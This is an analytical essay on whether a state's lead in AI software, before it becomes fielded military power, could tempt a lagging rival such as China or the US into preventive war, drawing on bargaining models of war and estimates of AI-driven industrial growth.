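# The gap between a lead in AI software and usable military power, and whether it invites attack

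## What the gap is and why it might invite attack

A state can improve its artificial intelligence (AI) much faster than its military power. Software can improve within weeks and costs almost nothing to copy, while ships, missiles, factories and crews take years to build or train. Some writers on AI and security fear this gap because a rival could see a great advantage coming and still have time to attack before it arrived.

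Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have forces of about equal strength. In January A's laboratories hand most of their research to their own AI models, and a year's work now takes a month. By June those models design radars, interceptors and drones better than any human team does. B's government knows roughly what has happened, because it has tried the models that A sells to the public and its spies have reported on the rest. Yet each state still has the same submarines, aircraft and missiles it had in January. If B waits, it may later face a state that can defeat it easily. If it attacks in June, it faces only A's old arsenal. In this example A is the leader and B is the lagging rival. A has gained a software lead, an advantage in the capability of its models and the speed of its AI research, but its hardware and weapons have not improved.

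### From software to weapons

To benefit from its lead on a battlefield, A needs fielded military power, which means large numbers of weapons, sensors and networks in the hands of forces trained to use them. The conversion lag is the time between gaining the software lead and fielding that power. The conversion takes six steps, which differ in how closely they can match the pace of software development.

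| Step | What it needs | Does it move at the speed of software? |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Research, and time on existing chips | Largely. A finished model is a file, and anyone who holds it can copy it. |
| More compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) | Chip plants, buildings, electricity | No |
| New weapon designs | Engineering work, then tests of real prototypes | In part. Drawings copy at once; test firings do not. |
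| Factories | Machine tools, robots, workers, materials | No |
| Weapons in number | Production runs and a steady supply of parts | No |
| Trained forces | Exercises, new tactics, maintenance crews | No, although weapons already in service can receive new code quickly |

These steps need not happen in strict order. More compute helps produce better models, and an air force can load better software into its old aircraft long before a new factory opens. AI may also shorten the physical steps by planning construction or running robots, but people or machines must still do the building. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country leading in AI would have abundant mental labour, but that this labour is worth most when combined with human hands, machines and raw materials, which are scattered around the world. Forethought imagines American AI systems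 telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. The first robots would then be in Germany, and so would many of the later robots they built. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing after such a breakthrough to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead.

Software can do harm by itself, chiefly by breaking into an opponent's computers. If hacking alone could paralyse an armed force, A could skip the factories, the production runs and most of the training, and there would hardly be a gap to worry about. Much of the disagreement over the danger is about how much of A's new strength could come from software alone.

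### Where the idea comes from

The ultimate fear is that the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other things that is enough for whoever holds it "to achieve complete world domination". Military dominance is the obvious way to reach that position. Forethought explores a quieter way, in which the leading country outgrows all the others without breaking any international norm. The group deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop this, a question B's government had to face in June.

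In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000, because the coalition's equipment was 20 or 30 years ahead. The comparison leaves out the conversion lag. The coalition's guided bombs and night sights were already in service with trained crews, whereas a software leader would still have to build its equivalents. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could multiply fast enough to bring the new weapons within years. He adds that if AI research sped up abruptly, a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because superhuman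 hacking could shut down older militaries before the new systems were in wide use. B would have some time to act in the first case but almost none in the second.

The thought that a state might attack because its position is about to worsen is far older than AI. The political scientist Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, traces the word "window", in the sense of a coming shift in power, to the 1970s. Historians had long described particular wars as preventive, he notes, but only in the 1980s did scholars begin to discuss windows as a cause of war in general. Richard Ned Lebow put the doubtful question in the title of a 1984 article, *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*

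Van Evera distinguishes two kinds of early attack. A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it believes that the other side is about to strike and that whoever moves first will gain. It makes a preventive attack to avoid fighting a stronger opponent later. Both sides can be tempted to pre-empt at once, but only the side in relative decline is tempted by prevention, since the rising side would rather wait. Better warning of an attack calms the fear behind pre-emption but does nothing about a power shift. B's attack in June would be preventive, because B expects A to be much stronger in a few years and does not think that A is about to strike.

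"Window of vulnerability" has been used in different senses. In the Cold War it meant an American fear that the Soviet Union could destroy nearly all of the land-based US missiles in a first strike. A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine objected that the thesis was purely Western and that no Soviet authority supported it, which shows that one side can see a window where the other does not. Van Evera uses the phrase for the growing weakness of a declining state. The Cold War sense fits AI better. Here the window is the period in which rivals can see the leader's advantage but the advantage cannot yet protect the leader, and a lagging rival would see that same period as a closing opportunity.

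### The United States and China in late 2026

In December 2026 the United States leads in AI models and China leads in manufacturing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a common index and found Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, in front. The best Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the file so that anybody can run it) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Using a different index that also covers closed Chinese models, the research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. The lag may grow again, to nine months at the upper end according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), because of export controls on chips and an American crackdown on distillation,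 the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. China accounts for about 28% of the value that manufacturing adds worldwide and the United States for about 17%, according to World Bank data in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). A United Nations projection in ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) shows the American share falling further by 2030. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States and dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). Its main shortage is of leading-edge chips, the great majority of which come from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

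So the real countries don't fit the example of A and B neatly. The state with the software lead has the smaller industrial base, which would tend to lengthen its conversion lag, while the state behind in software is better equipped for the factory steps once it has comparable models. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. A gap of three to seven months could also still be dangerous. At the pace in the example, where a month of research produces what used to take a year, a rival three months behind would be missing three years of progress at the old rate.

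### Five conditions for an attack

The hypothesis is that the lagging rival is most likely to attack while the lead is visible but not yet secure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out this worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, along with several reasons to doubt it. For the hypothesis to hold, five things must all be true, or the rival's leaders must at least believe they are. Their beliefs may matter more than the facts, since Van Evera argues that real windows of opportunity are few and seldom large, but that governments often exaggerate them.

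1. **The lag is long enough to act in.** B has to notice the lead, argue about it, decide and prepare. If A could become unassailable within weeks by hacking alone, B would probably be too late. A very long lag also lowers the danger, for a different reason. If A needs 15 years to build its new forces, B can use those years to copy the models, steal the designs and build factories of its own, and nothing forces it to fight this year. The hypothesis therefore needs a lag of middling length: too long for A to be safe at once, too short for B to catch up in peace. Estimates of the actual lag differ widely.

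2. **The rival can see the lead.** Public models are easy to test, but the answer depends on the test. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, was 95 days behind at its release on the general index that Raschka used. On tests of hacking skill, however, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest leading models. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, shows the opposite pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, likens it overall to an American model six months older, and in hacking to one only four months older. Models that a laboratory keeps to itself are harder still to judge, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the published scores earlier in private. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as one counts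 planes or missiles, so two governments may reach quite different views of the same balance. They think that preventive war would be especially likely if it were evident that the other side's systems were going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Until then, they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

3. **The leader cannot yet protect itself with what it has.** A's old arsenal does not vanish when its software improves. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. New software could also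 strengthen A's defences at once, for instance by finding the flaws in its own networks before B does. The window is open only if all of this together falls short of deterring B.

4. **An attack would set the leader back.** The steps that are slow to complete are also slow to repeat, which makes chip plants and data centres the natural targets. A trained model is another matter, because copies in other places would survive the loss of any one building, and so would most of the people who made it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would suffice. If B could delay A by only a few months, it would have started a war and still faced the future that it feared.

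5. **The rival expects war to cost less than falling behind.** This asks a great deal of B's leaders, who must weigh a certain and possibly nuclear war against a loss that has not happened yet. They would have to think the loss both terrible and lasting. Aschenbrenner gives them grounds for the first belief when he predicts that a leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before their use. The second is shakier. Forethought expects technology to spread unless the leader makes a large and coordinated effort to contain it, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage would make any lead short-lived. B might also prefer a bargain to either outcome, but there it meets the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot easily bind itself not to use its later strength.

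## Bargaining models: when an expected loss of power makes attack worthwhile

A war between A and B would destroy part of whatever they were fighting over. Both should therefore prefer to settle beforehand on roughly what the war would have given them, and keep what it would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called the fact that states still fight despite these losses the central puzzle about war. Suppose the two states dispute something worth 10, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them 1. Each can then expect 5 − 1 = 4 from a war, so both would do better under any division that gives each of them more than 4, such as an equal split of 5 each.

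A has no wish to fight while it is still weak, so an explanation of war must show why A cannot buy B off, as well as why B could gain by attacking. Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is that leaders have reason to hide or exaggerate what they know about their own strength and resolve, so each side may misjudge what the other would accept. The other is the commitment problem. He also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but thought that states could usually settle them by adding side payments. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points out that even without side payments, the two states could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway, which is again a commitment problem.

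A coming shift in power is the simplest case of the commitment problem. A can make large concessions to B this year, but B also wants compensation for all the years after A's new weapons arrive, when nothing will oblige A to provide it. This problem arises even if A is not malicious. In Fearon's model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid the costs of war. Once A is stronger, it demands more, and B gives way because fighting would be worse. B therefore attacks early to avoid having to accept those terms later, even if it never expects A to invade.

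Fearon uses Russia before 1914 as an example. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise would not have been worth making because it was so obviously unenforceable. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a refusal.

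B also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than yield. If it could, A's new strength would gain A nothing, and B would have no reason to fight now. One way for B to bind itself would be to automate nuclear launch decisions, which Rendall and colleagues suggest might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

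### The sums for a lagging rival

Let the disputed stake be worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. It could be territory, markets or influence over neighbouring states. Both sides care somewhat less about later years, so they multiply the value of each further year by a discount factor d. With d = 0.9, holding the stake for ever is worth V = 1/(1 − d) = 10. B would win a war today with probability p = 0.5, the winner would keep the stake for good, and the fighting would cost B an amount c = 1. Attacking now is therefore worth

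pV − c = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

The best deal that A can offer gives B the entire stake in each of the L years of the conversion lag. After that, A has no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting. B's chance of winning will have fallen to q = 0.05, so a war would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5. B would not fight, and it would get nothing. In general the deal is worth

(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × max(0, qV − c),

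where the first term is the stake held for L years and the second is whatever B can still extort afterwards.

| Length of the lag | Best possible deal | Attack now, if war costs B 1 | Attack now, if war costs B 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 years | 1.90 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 years | 2.71 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 years | 3.44 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 years | 4.10 | 4 | 1 |

At the lower cost of war, B does better to attack when four years or fewer remain, even if A offers to surrender everything in dispute for that whole time. At the higher cost, B gains nothing by attacking even when the lag is a single year, and it strictly prefers a deal if the lag is longer.

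These figures are very sensitive to patience, so they do not forecast how many dangerous years there would be. If d is 0.8, attack beats the best deal only at a one-year lag. If d is 0.95, it does so at every lag up to 11 years. A government that thinks in decades has much more to lose from a permanent decline than one that thinks about the next election, so in the model the more patient government is more dangerous.

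Powell puts the trade-off between the size of the shift and the cost of war into one line. Let f be the share of the stake that a war would destroy and s the fall in B's chance of winning from one period to the next. For very patient states, war pays if

s(1 − f) > f.

A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 makes s equal to 0.45, and B then gains by fighting if the war would destroy less than about 31% of what is at stake. Since s cannot be greater than 1, B never gains from a war that destroys half the stake or more, however large the shift. A nuclear war could easily destroy that much, so B's decision depends heavily on whether it thinks it could keep a war limited. Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival could judge a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip plants to be containable, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

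Fearon doubts that AI will cause a shift as large as the one in this example. He argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds do, will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, B could still do A unbearable harm after the lag ends. B's bargaining position would then weaken much less than a drop from 0.5 to 0.05 implies, and A would still have to offer B something in peacetime.

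### When in the lag the attack would come

At a five-year lag, the best deal A can offer is worth slightly more to B than an attack, 4.10 against 4, so B has a reason not to fight at once. But B can reconsider a year later, when only four years remain and attacking is worth more than anything A can still offer.

If B's odds hold steady throughout the lag, B does best to accept A's concessions and attack later. One year of full concessions followed by an attack is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Four years of them, with the attack in the fifth and last year, are worth 3.44 + 0.6561 × 4 = 6.06. But A doesn't need to concede the whole stake. It can delay the attack for a year by offering B 0.4 of the stake, because 0.4 + 0.9 × 4 equals the 4 that B would get by attacking now. A also gains from the delay, since it keeps the other 0.6. The two can therefore put off the war each year until the last, when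 B attacks because even the whole stake is worth only 1 to it, compared with 4 from attacking.

Falling odds change this. Suppose B's chance of winning will drop to 0.4 after one year, so that a war next year will be worth 3. Even if A hands over the entire stake during that year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. That is less than the 4 that war is worth now, so B attacks at once. A could offer to hand over everything for all five years, which would be worth 4.10 if A kept its promise. But once B has weakened, A could cut its concessions to whatever is enough to keep B from fighting. The commitment problem therefore arises during the lag as well as at its end.

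A slow enough decline does not lead to war. If B's odds fall evenly from 0.5 to 0.05 over seven years, or by about 0.064 a year, A can always offer enough to keep the peace, though B must receive about 98% of the stake in the first year and 91% in the second. If the same decline takes six years, even the whole stake is too little in the first year. This fits Powell's general result that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

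| How B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | What B does |
|---|---|
| It holds for five years, then collapses | Takes 0.4 of the stake each year and attacks in the fifth |
| It drops to 0.4 within a year, with the rest to follow | Attacks at once |
| It slides evenly over seven years | Never attacks, provided that A gives up nearly everything at first |

The table shows that a software lead can create two separate dangers, which writers on the subject tend to treat as one. If the balance would change only when A's factories deliver new weapons, B has no reason to attack when the lead first appears. The dangerous time comes years later, shortly before the weapons enter service. If software alone weakens B from the first months, through hacking or better use of A's existing aircraft and missiles, B is under pressure straight away. A long lag between the software lead and the new weapons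 gives the two governments time to bargain, but only while B can wait without losing too much power.

B also has to know which year is the last before its power collapses. Suppose that each year there is some chance that the collapse comes overnight and B misses its opportunity to attack. If that chance is above one in six, B does better to attack at once, even if A hands over the whole stake while B waits. Uncertainty about the timing of the shift can therefore lead B to attack earlier, while A is still years from having the weapons B fears.

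### Attacks on suspicion

The example so far assumes that both states know the shift is coming and that A cannot prevent it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. In their model, peace holds if rivals can observe the investment perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters A from investing. In the example, A would prefer an equal split worth 5 to a war worth 4, so it would not start the project. If B cannot see the investment, A may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret. That would be worth 9.5 to A, which would get half the stake for one year and all of it afterward. B knows that A is tempted, so it may strike without conclusive evidence that any project exists.

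Suppose that a secret project would shift power in a year, that without one the two states would go on sharing the stake equally, and that A gives B the whole stake this year as a gesture of goodwill. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to B if there is no project, and 1 if there is one. B attacks as soon as it puts the chance of a project above one in three. At a suspicion only just above that level, almost two attacks in three would fall on a state that had no secret project.

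Such a suspicion would be hard to dispel, since outsiders would struggle to distinguish an AI project that could transform an armed force from one that writes better software. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a clandestine cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Each side could then go to war expecting to win. This is the first of Fearon's two explanations for war, and it can operate alongside the second, the commitment problem.

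The peaceful half of Debs and Monteiro's result also applies poorly to AI. It requires that A be able to forgo the investment and lose less by doing so than it would in a war. Unlike a country that stopped building a secret missile, a country that stopped improving its AI would lose medicines, industrial growth and the profits of its largest companies. B's threat would have to outweigh all these losses.

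Katzke and Futerman list three circumstances in which a state could race to superintelligence without serious risk of attack: its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they can win. They think a project of the required scale probably cannot be kept secret. Secrecy is also unattractive on Debs and Monteiro's argument, because a rival that knows it cannot observe the project may attack on suspicion. If rivals believe they can win, the race has to be close, so the state that started it cannot be sure of winning either.

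In an essay that Perry World House published alongside Fearon's, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could improve stability, because the risk comes largely from a long period in which nobody knows how far the technology has got. Faster development could reduce misjudgement, but it also makes the shift in power steeper, and a steep shift is what causes a declining state to attack even when it judges the situation correctly. Clearer information may even remove that state's last reason for holding back. Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

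### How much rests on the assumptions

The model assumes that the winner keeps the stake for ever, which overstates the case for attack. Suppose instead that a successful strike only delays A's programme, after which A recovers its lead and B gets nothing. If the delay is three years, the attack is worth 0.5 × 2.71 − 1, or about 0.36, and B would do better to accept a single year of concessions. Attack is worthwhile only if victory delays A by at least five years. B may also expect its own weakness to end. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that a rival might expect even a decisive advantage to be temporary. If B faces a one-year lag but expects to be A's equal again after three years of weakness, waiting is worth about 4.28 and B does not attack. If it expects four years of weakness, waiting is worth only 3.95, so B attacks.

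**States as single actors.** Powell shows how two countries can go to war even if neither would want to when acting as a single actor. A faction in power may prefer to fight if victory would help it stay there, because a larger share of what remains after a war can be worth more to it than a smaller share of the whole. Suppose that the odds of winning are even, that war would destroy a fifth of the stake, and that the rulers must give the opposition at least a tenth of the country's wealth. By Powell's formula, rulers with an even chance of staying in power in peacetime would choose war if victory raised that chance above about 81%. The opposition would be willing to promise to let them keep what they have, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards.

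Private companies make many of the decisions about AI in the United States, so a president who promised to slow down would be promising on behalf of companies that had not agreed to it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the model of a single decision-maker as somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States, although Washington would probably take a more active part if China began to sabotage American projects. B's government may not distinguish between American companies and the state at all. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which found that they consistently treated a private firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

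The example assumes that A and B make no agreement on the shift itself. Their deals divide the stake and leave A's build-up untouched, but they could also agree to limit the build-up. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength if that spares it an attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory would let its neighbours gain some too. A might share its models or let B buy advanced chips, so that B's odds fell more slowly. The seven-year slide shows how much difference a slower fall can make. B would need to be able to check that A was keeping such an agreement. Rendall and colleagues report hopes that advanced AI might help to monitor arms agreements and make commitments binding, but it would have to do so before the shift that B fears.

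Concessions can also create danger when the thing conceded is a source of military strength. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory. As long as each transfer shifts the balance of power only slightly, the stronger state keeps demanding a little more and the weaker state keeps conceding, without a war. War becomes possible when a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance sharply. Taiwan's chip plants could have the same effect in a dispute over AI if giving them up would decide who led in compute.

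Most of these models leave out the cost of maintaining defences. Powell includes it and finds that war can occur without any shift in power. A state that could deter its opponent indefinitely may still prefer to fight, because staying armed indefinitely would cost more than one war. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". A lagging rival could reason the same way if matching each new generation of AI weapons took a growing share of its budget.

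### Formal models of an AI race

Most mathematical models of AI competition cover whether states will race and leave out the possibility that one of them will attack. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI. Both accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. The runner-up always receives a positive payoff because the technology eventually spreads to it. That assumption removes the fear behind a preventive attack, so the result has little bearing on whether B would strike.

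Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, comes closer. He starts with a one-off game in which the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the chance of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable, even repetition, which game theorists often expect to encourage cooperation. Fearon's comparison of states to two gunslingers suggests why repetition may not help. Someone who may be dead after the first round cannot rely on punishing a betrayal in the second. Root's game turns towards cooperation only when he includes dangers that threaten both countries and accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

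Katzke and Futerman also rely heavily on shared danger when they dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other was doing so. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Which dilemma states face depends on how their leaders weigh the prize against the risk of losing control, and a mathematical model cannot settle that. The difference matters a good deal for B, because inspections could end the race before any window opened if it is a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma A would cheat if it thought it could get away with it, so B would also need a way to punish A.

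The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and judges commitment problems to be the greater danger. Patell and Guest model B's decision most explicitly. In their game, A is either restrained or aggressive, and B cannot tell which. A first makes a costly gesture, and B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

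B cannot learn whether A is aggressive or restrained from a gesture that burdens A equally whatever it does later. An aggressive A expects to gain from dominating B afterwards, so it has even more reason than a restrained A to avoid an early war, and it will accept any burden that a restrained A would accept. A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its word can keep the peace, but the penalty must be at least as large as everything an aggressive A would gain by dominating B. That may be far more than any government has ever put at risk to back a promise.

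Even a penalty of that size can fail if governments change. State A may be restrained now but become aggressive under a new president, or its current president may be tempted by overwhelming power. B attacks when the probability of such a change is greater than c/V_B, where c is again the cost of war and V_B is B's loss if A uses its advantage. If domination would be four times as bad for B as a war, B attacks when that probability is above one in four.

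In Patell and Guest's game, diplomacy could remove B's reason to attack if it convinced B that A was restrained and would remain so, because a restrained A gains nothing by exploiting its advantage. Fearon's A, however, always has something to gain from its new strength, even if that is only a better bargain in some regional dispute. Knowing that A was restrained would therefore reassure B about conquest but not about the steady loss of influence that Fearon has in mind. Whether B attacks then depends on the size of that smaller loss, since a rival might well risk a nuclear war to avoid destruction but would hardly do so over trade terms or influence in a neighbouring state.

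B's doubts can also favour peace. Patell and Guest note that a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it to crush its opponents. If B gave each of these an even chance, independently of the others, it would put the danger of domination at one in eight. That is below the one-in-four threshold that applies when domination is four times as bad as war, so B would wait. A breakthrough that confirmed the first two would raise the danger to one in two, and B would attack unless A could persuade it that the third was unlikely.

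## Growth models: how fast AI could expand physical production

In the bargaining examples, B's decision depended on how many years A needed to turn its lead into weapons and how fast B's chances fell in the meantime. Nobody can observe either in advance, but several researchers have estimated how fast an economy could grow once AI and robots did all the work. They call this an industrial explosion because robots would build factories that built more robots and factories.

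Growth models predict that software will advance before physical production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives three reasons. Office work is easier to automate than manual work because it happens on computers and leaves documents AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Forethought also estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. Finally, software can be copied quickly, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them.

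### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought divides the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, so A could start without building any robots. A's models could watch a worker through a phone camera, give advice on each task and coordinate whole building sites. Forethought guesses that individual workers would produce about twice as much, that better-run firms would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold gain.

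The factor of three for better-run firms looks generous, since it assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. He estimates that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap comes from problems AI could fix, such as poor management. The rest comes from location, pricing and measurement error.

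In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, but Forethought used two methods to estimate that self-replicating robot factories could double in about a year with today's physical technology.

One way to estimate how fast AI could expand physical production is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital. If all of that had gone into new factories and machines, manufacturers could have duplicated their physical capital in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because it expects AI management to raise productivity two- to fourfold, which is a guess. The calculation also leaves out wages, which are roughly half the cost of making physical capital, though Forethought expects round-the-clock operation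 to outweigh this omission. Nor does it account for construction time, which is often more than a year for complex factories.

The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a good worker might do $240,000 worth of work a year, and it costs about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought considers this too fast, because such growth would need new factories within weeks, at enormous expense. Allowing for that raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers lower it to about one. Forethought gives this method less weight. Another weakness is that it values robots' work at today's wages, which would probably fall once there were hundreds of millions of robots. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of about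 a year, but its appendix gives "a few years".

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought estimates this from experience curves, which show how far costs fall each time cumulative production doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings. If robots followed the same curve, a one-year doubling time would shrink to six months after three years, to three months after four and a half, and to about six weeks after five and a quarter. If halving the cost took five doublings, reaching six months would take five years. Forethought has no trustworthy data for robots and borrows its curves from other industries, where halving the cost takes between one and ten doublings. It also acknowledges that one slow-improving kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

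The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build almost anything. Forethought bases its maximum growth rate on biology, where fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same comparison, but notes that industrial expansion, unlike fruit fly reproduction, requires planning approval. These examples show that fast replication is physically possible, but not when engineers could achieve it.

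### An estimate from input-output tables

Binder (2026) gives a more thorough estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

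Binder calculates the fastest growth possible if robots do all the work and the economy reinvests everything it makes. In a made-up economy with a single industry, machines worth 100 produce goods worth 160 a year. Materials and power use up 90 of this, and replacing worn-out machines takes another 10. The remaining 60 becomes new machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. Binder does the same calculation for all industries at once, looking for the mix in which they can all grow at the same pace without any running short of supplies.

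He finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the full calculation, with a doubling time of about 14 months if factories run at the pace of a national emergency and nine months if they never stop. Part 3 estimates four to eight months if production methods are redesigned for cheap robot labour. Construction delays matter more at such speeds. If new machines take six months to install, tripling the productivity of the invented economy above cuts its doubling time from about 18 months to eight rather than six.

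These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but the American economy makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, machinery and metal production could double within months of full automation, but electricity production would take about four years to double, and then about two more to double again. If Americans invested only 30% of output and each project took a year to come into use, the first doubling would take nearly seven years.

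Binder and Forethought reach similar figures, but they did not work independently. Forethought credits Binder, among others, with suggesting the comparison between a factory's output and its value, and Binder thanks Forethought's Tom Davidson for comments. Both rely on American data and today's machines, and both assume that AI can already do every physical job that growth requires. Binder's estimate is sounder because it follows the supply chain down to mines and power stations. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

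Neither estimate allows for a war or a blockade. Binder's transition model assumes that existing trade continues, which is a large assumption because the leader buys its best chips from Taiwan. Another reader argued in the comments on Part 1 that the most advanced chip plants could be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small share of the capital needed for growth, but he had not studied the question in detail.

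### When the leader would outproduce its rival

Suppose A makes 100 missile interceptors a year and B makes 400. If A's output doubles every year while B's stays the same, A matches B's output after two years. If B starts at 800, A takes three years. In general, A takes T × log₂R years, where T is A's doubling time and R is the ratio of B's initial output to A's.

But armies fight with the weapons they have accumulated, and overtaking a rival's large stockpile takes longer than overtaking its annual production. The last two columns of the table show results if each side starts with a stockpile equal to ten years of its own output and no weapons wear out.

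| A's output doubles every | Years to match B's yearly output, if B starts 4 times larger | The same, if B starts 8 times larger | Years to match B's arsenal, if B starts 4 times larger | The same, if B starts 8 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| 4 years | 8 | 12 | 16.6 | 21.7 |

If A's production doubles every year and B's arsenal starts four times larger, A's share of the combined arsenal rises only from 20% to 23% in the first two years. It reaches 36% after four years and 61% after six. If the odds of winning a war depended on the relative size of the arsenals, the pressure on B to attack would build only after the first two years.

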